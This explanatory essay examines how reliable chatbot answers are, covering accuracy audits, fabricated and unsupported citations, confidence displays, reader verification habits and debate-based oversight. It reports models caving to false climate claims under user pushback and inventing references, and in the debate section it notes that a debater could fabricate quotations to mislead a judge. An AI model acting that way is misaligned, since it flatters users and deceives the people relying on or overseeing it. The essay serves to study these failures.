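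Models sold under the same brand name can also perform very differently. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Anthropic's paid Claude Opus 5 passed 61% of the time and its free Claude Haiku 4.5 only 18%, so two people who both use Claude may have very different experiences. In the news study, OpenAI's GPT-5 was 16 percentage points more accurate than its older GPT-4o mini. Settings make a smaller difference. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on AA-Omniscience at its maximum effort level and 64 at two levels below that.

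Auditors don't always test the product that people use. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Several repeated the misinformation, even after the charity had published articles about it. OpenAI and Google objected that the testers had used outdated models and reached them through the API, the connection for software developers, instead of the public apps. An app may search the web when the same model in the API doesn't, and in the news study, search made a difference of more than 30 points. The objection would matter a great deal for questions about recent events, though many businesses build their own chatbots on the API.

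### Days and wording

For the later report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The questions covered simple facts and disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many of them accurately, and on some of the more sensitive subjects none repeated the central falsehood. But some presented old policies as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, chatbots clearly gave inconsistent answers, and one failed to give a coherent answer at all.

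Asking the same question every day finds errors that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer on one day in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error, while one who asks on 70 days has less than a 0.1% chance. However, 70 answers to each of 22 questions are still evidence about only 22 questions. Full Fact also can't tell from daily answers alone whether a change came from an update, new search results or randomness in how the model chooses words. Asking several times on the same day would help to separate these causes.

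Average accuracy seems steadier than individual answers. The scores of the five stronger chatbots in the news study typically varied by one to three percentage points from day to day, about what chance would produce with 150 new questions a day. This shouldn't reassure a reader much, because the average stays the same if one answer goes from right to wrong while another goes from wrong to right.

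The wording of a prompt also affects accuracy, often unexpectedly. The Open Data Institute tested models with *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), a set of more than 22,000 artificial questions of the kind British people might ask about public services, such as benefits, taxes or licences. Adding examples to the prompt, which people often do to help a model, lowered accuracy. Quality also varied enormously, with a long tail of poor results. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that quality was especially uneven on specialised or less common questions, which is consistent with the research on rare facts.

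Almost all of these tests also mark only the first answer, but a person may go on to argue with it. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes a study backed by UNESCO and University College London. The study found an accuracy of only 33.8% on questions that required analysis of climate policy, and every model eventually gave up accurate statements about the climate when users objected. A chatbot can therefore do well on a test of single questions and still leave a sceptical user with a false belief.

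### Can a reader use any of these figures?

Two tests ranked Grok, Claude and ChatGPT in opposite orders, which suggests that the tests don't measure a stable property of each chatbot. In the news study, Grok 4 got 95.0% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that in Forum AI's audit, ChatGPT scored 91.1% for factual accuracy, Claude 58.9% and Grok 57.1%. Grok's score was the lowest of the four chatbots in that audit. The two tests used different questions and marked the answers differently, and the models behind the brand names may have changed in the months between.

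Other findings are consistent enough for a reader to act on. She will usually get more accurate answers if she uses a recent, paid version that can search, and if her question is about a common subject and contains no mistakes. But these findings show only whether accuracy rises or falls. Suzgun and colleagues tested false details only in English, so their results don't show how accurate an answer will be when someone asks in Hindi and also gets a name wrong. Accuracy might fall by the sum of the two effects, or by more or less than that. Real questions often combine several such difficulties, but testers have mostly studied them one at a time.

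A published accuracy figure is most useful when the questions come from one narrow field and the product stays the same. A hospital that tests a fixed version of a chatbot on 500 of its own pharmacists' questions would learn roughly how often that version will be right on the next 500. None of the public benchmarks or audits gives nearly as good an estimate for a member of the public who asks a general chatbot about a medicine, because none drew its questions at random from those such people ask.

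### A test on real questions

Providers have the conversations that testers lack. With users' consent, a provider could give an independent body a random sample of each month's factual questions, with personal details removed but the original language, wording and mistakes intact. The testers would put each question to the ordinary app several times, on different days and in a few different wordings. Graders who didn't know which chatbot had written an answer would mark its claims as true, false or unsettled, and record omissions and refusals separately. Readers could then see whether a figure like Saturn's 57% mainly reflects false statements or omissions.

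The amount of testing would be manageable. When accuracy is near 90%, a sample of 400 questions usually measures it to within three percentage points. Asking that many in each of 20 subjects in one language would produce 8,000 answers, fewer than the 10,000 that Saturn assessed, though repeating and rewording the questions would add more. Smaller languages would need their own samples, and some may not have enough questions or graders.

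To check whether the results are predictive, the testers would publish the accuracy for each subject and language, then compare it with the next month's sample and with a new sample after every update. Suppose a chatbot answered 93% of questions about medicines correctly in March and stayed within a few points of that through the spring and the next update. A reader could then take 93% as a fair estimate of the chance that its answer to her own question about medicines is right, unless she knew the question concerned a rare medicine. If the figure moved by ten points with each update, or if rewording a question changed the answer about half the time, the March result would be of little use to her in April.

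## Can readers who cannot check use citations and stated confidence?

Even if a provider published good accuracy figures, a reader would rarely have them at hand when she needed them. She usually has only the answer and what comes with it, such as a link, a phrase like "I'm fairly sure", or a confidence percentage. These signals help her only if they tend to differ between true and false answers and she responds to the difference.

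*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader and what she intends to do. A real study of adults may support a claim about a dose and still be the wrong source for the parent of a small child. Most of the measurements address the first two questions.

### Do the cited pages exist?

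In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the article among the first three results, so the task should have been easy. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools invented links, cited copies instead of originals, and generally guessed when they should have declined to answer. Confidently wrong answers were more common from the paid versions than from the free ones. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee that the tools would cite its articles correctly.

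*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. The worst results came from a "deep research" agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report.

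References to medical papers vary even more. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked ChatGPT-5 for references on bone and joint treatment and compared 2,736 of them with the PubMed database. They classed 7% as fabricated, though this could include real papers that PubMed doesn't list. Only 49% of the references were correct in every detail, and 8% of answers had a completely correct list. Readers can still find a paper if the only error in the reference is a wrong page number.

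*Trust, truth and transparency* found that five of nine models invented no references when asked about surgery, while Grok 3 invented 34% of its references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers verified all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. How well a topic is covered probably explains some of the variation. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references when asked about science with a broad, established consensus.

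Providers could fix most dead links without improving the model. Rao and his coauthors wrote a short program that tests an address and looks for it in the archive, and let three models use it to correct their own citations. The share of clearly broken links fell below 1% for all three. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of addresses, mostly because websites blocked it or charged for access, but a check of a sample suggested that most of those pages existed.

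### Do the pages support the claims?

Citations lead to a working page much more often than they support the claim they are attached to. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

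*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 newer models, which used a search tool to write reports on research questions. A language model judged whether each cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each check for four of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
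|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Letting models search more reduced the share of their claims that the cited pages supported. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools only twice, that share was 79%, but with up to 150 uses it was 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Almost all the links still opened and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

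The percentages depend heavily on the method. Onweller and her coauthors counted a link at the end of a passage as a citation for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the link may not have been meant to cover. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that a checker who reads only the beginning of each source will find several times too many unsupported citations. All the models in the table now have successors. But these problems cannot easily explain such a large gap between how often citations are on topic and how often they support the claim, and Wu and his coauthors had doctors confirm their results.

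Software could also check whether a cited source supports the claim, and remove citations that fail, but this is much harder than testing links. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* used the conformal method described earlier to set a threshold that caught 90% of mismatched citations in a calibration set, but those mismatches were easy to detect. The same threshold caught only 37% of claims that people had labelled as unsupported.

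### What a citation tells the reader

A link, like the agreement of Goldman's second expert, is evidence for a claim only if it accompanies true claims more often than false ones. If a system attaches a working link to nearly everything it writes, the presence of a link is almost no evidence that a claim is true.

Readers learn more by opening the link. Suppose that 90% of a system's claims are true, and that the cited page supports 70% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. If the page supports a claim, the probability that the claim is true rises from 90% to about 97%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 77%. The claim is still probably true, so a bad citation doesn't prove that an answer is false. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that a third of GPT-5's references on an orthopaedic exam were fabricated or misrepresented, and that the problem persisted when its answers were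 correct.

### How often readers open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. An AI summary appeared in 12,593 of their Google searches, and they clicked a source cited in the summary 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, and many of the searches were probably too trivial for people to bother checking the answers.

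People describe themselves as more careful than this. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use chatbots. Only 39 said they never verified the answers and 14 said they always did, leaving almost 95% who said they sometimes did. Both results can be right, since someone who opens one link in a hundred does sometimes verify.

People check far more often in experiments that put the tools for checking in front of them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, paid 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions using prepared AI answers, links and a search panel. Participants who saw no display of the AI's uncertainty clicked a link on about 56% of questions. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so someone who believed them all would have scored 50%. These participants scored 66%, which suggests that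 checking and their own judgement helped somewhat. But one participant who reported careful web searches and great confidence scored only 50%.

### Trust in links that nobody opens

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. The citations were relevant web addresses for some participants and random ones taken from other people's questions for the rest. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

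According to the paper's summary, citations raised trust even when they were random. The paper's statistical model gives weaker support for this, because trust was only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and the paper reports no overall test of that difference. But participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it, which they did for under 10% of answers. For the other answers, relevant and random citations looked identical, so much of the difference between them may be due to chance. The increase of about 0.4 points for citations in general is probably a better estimate of how much an unopened link raises trust, whatever it links to.

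Even that estimate is uncertain, because the analysis treated ten ratings from the same person as if they came from ten people. The effect is also small, but it fits what one person interviewed by Warren and her coauthors said about links: "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research."

Participants who looked at a random address did not trust the chatbot's later answers measurably less. If that holds more generally, readers who discover a bad citation may treat it as a problem with one answer and trust later answers as much as before.

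### What models know and what readers think they know

Models often have information about their own accuracy that doesn't reach the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

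When one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o is higher for the right one about 75%, 75% and 78% of the time, respectively. Chance would give 50%. People who read the same models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

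When an explanation of around 100 words replaced a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", participants became more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reader who asks a chatbot to explain its answer may therefore become more convinced without good reason.

Readers do respond to hedges, rating "I am sure" answers as most likely to be right, "I am somewhat sure" answers as less likely, and "I am not sure" answers as least likely. When Steyvers and his coauthors looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because these cases were selected from existing data, the finding still needs to be tested in a trial where a model hedges according to its confidence from the start.

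Although participants' estimates were better when the wording matched the model's confidence, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't tell them which of the other three was right. Outside an experiment, a reader who distrusts an answer about a medicine can ask a pharmacist. A hedge is useful mainly if it leads the reader to ask someone who knows, and this experiment couldn't measure whether it does.

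### Percentages, labels and coloured words

Some designers would rather display confidence separately than rely on the model's wording. The eight people Warren and her coauthors interviewed wanted this, but disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

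In the same project, 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a combination of icons and wording, or no signal. The signals had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the signal. The experiment measured people's impressions of the chatbot, so it can't show whether the signals would lead people to hold more true beliefs.

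Villavicencio and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's final answers. They compared showing no uncertainty with three ways of displaying it: one figure for the whole answer, a separate figure for each reasoning step, and red shading on the words with the highest uncertainty. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. The shading made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time instead of 67%). The step-by-step figures made people click links on fewer questions (32% instead of 56%) and also search the web less.

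The uncertainty figures in this study came from GPT-4o mini, an old and often overconfident model, and 48 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest improvement. A better-calibrated current model might help more. But the drop in link-clicking is a concern for any such display, because readers may rely on the AI's stated confidence instead of checking.

### Can a few readers who check protect the rest?

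Perhaps chatbot users can rely on a careful minority, as Wikipedia's readers do. If each of N readers has a probability c of checking a statement and reporting an error, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − c)ᴺ

If each of an article's 500 readers has a 1% chance (c) of checking it and reporting an error, the probability that at least one of them does so is over 99%. With c at 0.1%, it is still 39%. But a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so the probability is just c.

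Defenders of the argument can reply that many people ask the same question and get much the same answer, so a provider could use their complaints to find and correct a common error. A few careful customers might also protect the rest if providers who gave false answers lost those customers to better rivals. Economists have made this second argument about the small print in contracts. However, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), found that only one or two in a thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement, which is probably too few to influence sellers.

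A minority of careful readers who check answers can protect other readers fairly well on popular questions. They can't protect someone who asks about the treasurer of a small town, because perhaps nobody else will ever ask about her. Models also make more errors about obscure facts like this, so readers get the least protection where they need it most. Providers could extend the protection somewhat by storing checked answers and showing them to the next person who asks, much as an encyclopedia does, but this would help only when someone asks the same question again.

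### Do arguments between models help?

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find an error herself could recognise it once the opposing system pointed it out. This would help with Goldman's problem of the novice and the experts if exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one.

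Researchers usually test debate with questions about a long story that the debaters can read in full but the judge can't. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that people did about as well without the arguments as with them. Later experiments were more favourable. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate.

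In the successful experiments, debaters could quote the story and the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine, so the judge had evidence as well as rhetoric. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges. These judges did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

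These experiments also guarantee that one of the debaters is defending the right answer. A reader asking for Kalai's birthday might see one debater argue for 3 July and the other for 15 June, when both dates are wrong. Debate looks most promising for questions where good documents exist but the reader has trouble judging them, such as whether a medical study supports a treatment. Even then, software would have to check the quotations, because a debater could invent them.

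### Measuring what readers end up believing

Citations and stated confidence can raise readers' trust without helping them find the truth, so trust ratings can't show whether these signals work. Measuring the accuracy of the answers isn't enough either. ScienceAlert describes a study in which chatbots on their own got the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, but people using the same chatbots were right less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them.

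A better trial would give several thousand people ordinary access to a chatbot for a few weeks, and include questions they would plausibly ask but couldn't answer themselves. Researchers would randomly assign each person to receive answers alone or answers with ordinary links, irrelevant links, passages that software had matched to the claims, or confidence percentages calibrated on similar questions. They would not pay or remind people to check the answers. A week later, they would ask people what they believed about the questions and how sure they were, then correct any false beliefs.

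Suppose 90 of every 100 answers were true. A reader who believed them all would hold 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. If matched passages led readers to reject six of the false answers and only three of the true ones, they would hold 87 true beliefs and four false ones, so about 96% of their beliefs would be true. If they rejected true and false answers in equal proportion, the passages would only have made them more suspicious. Comparing ordinary links with irrelevant ones would show how much of any benefit came from the sources themselves. If readers given irrelevant links held as many true beliefs and as few false ones as readers given ordinary links, the ordinary links would not be helping people who don't check.
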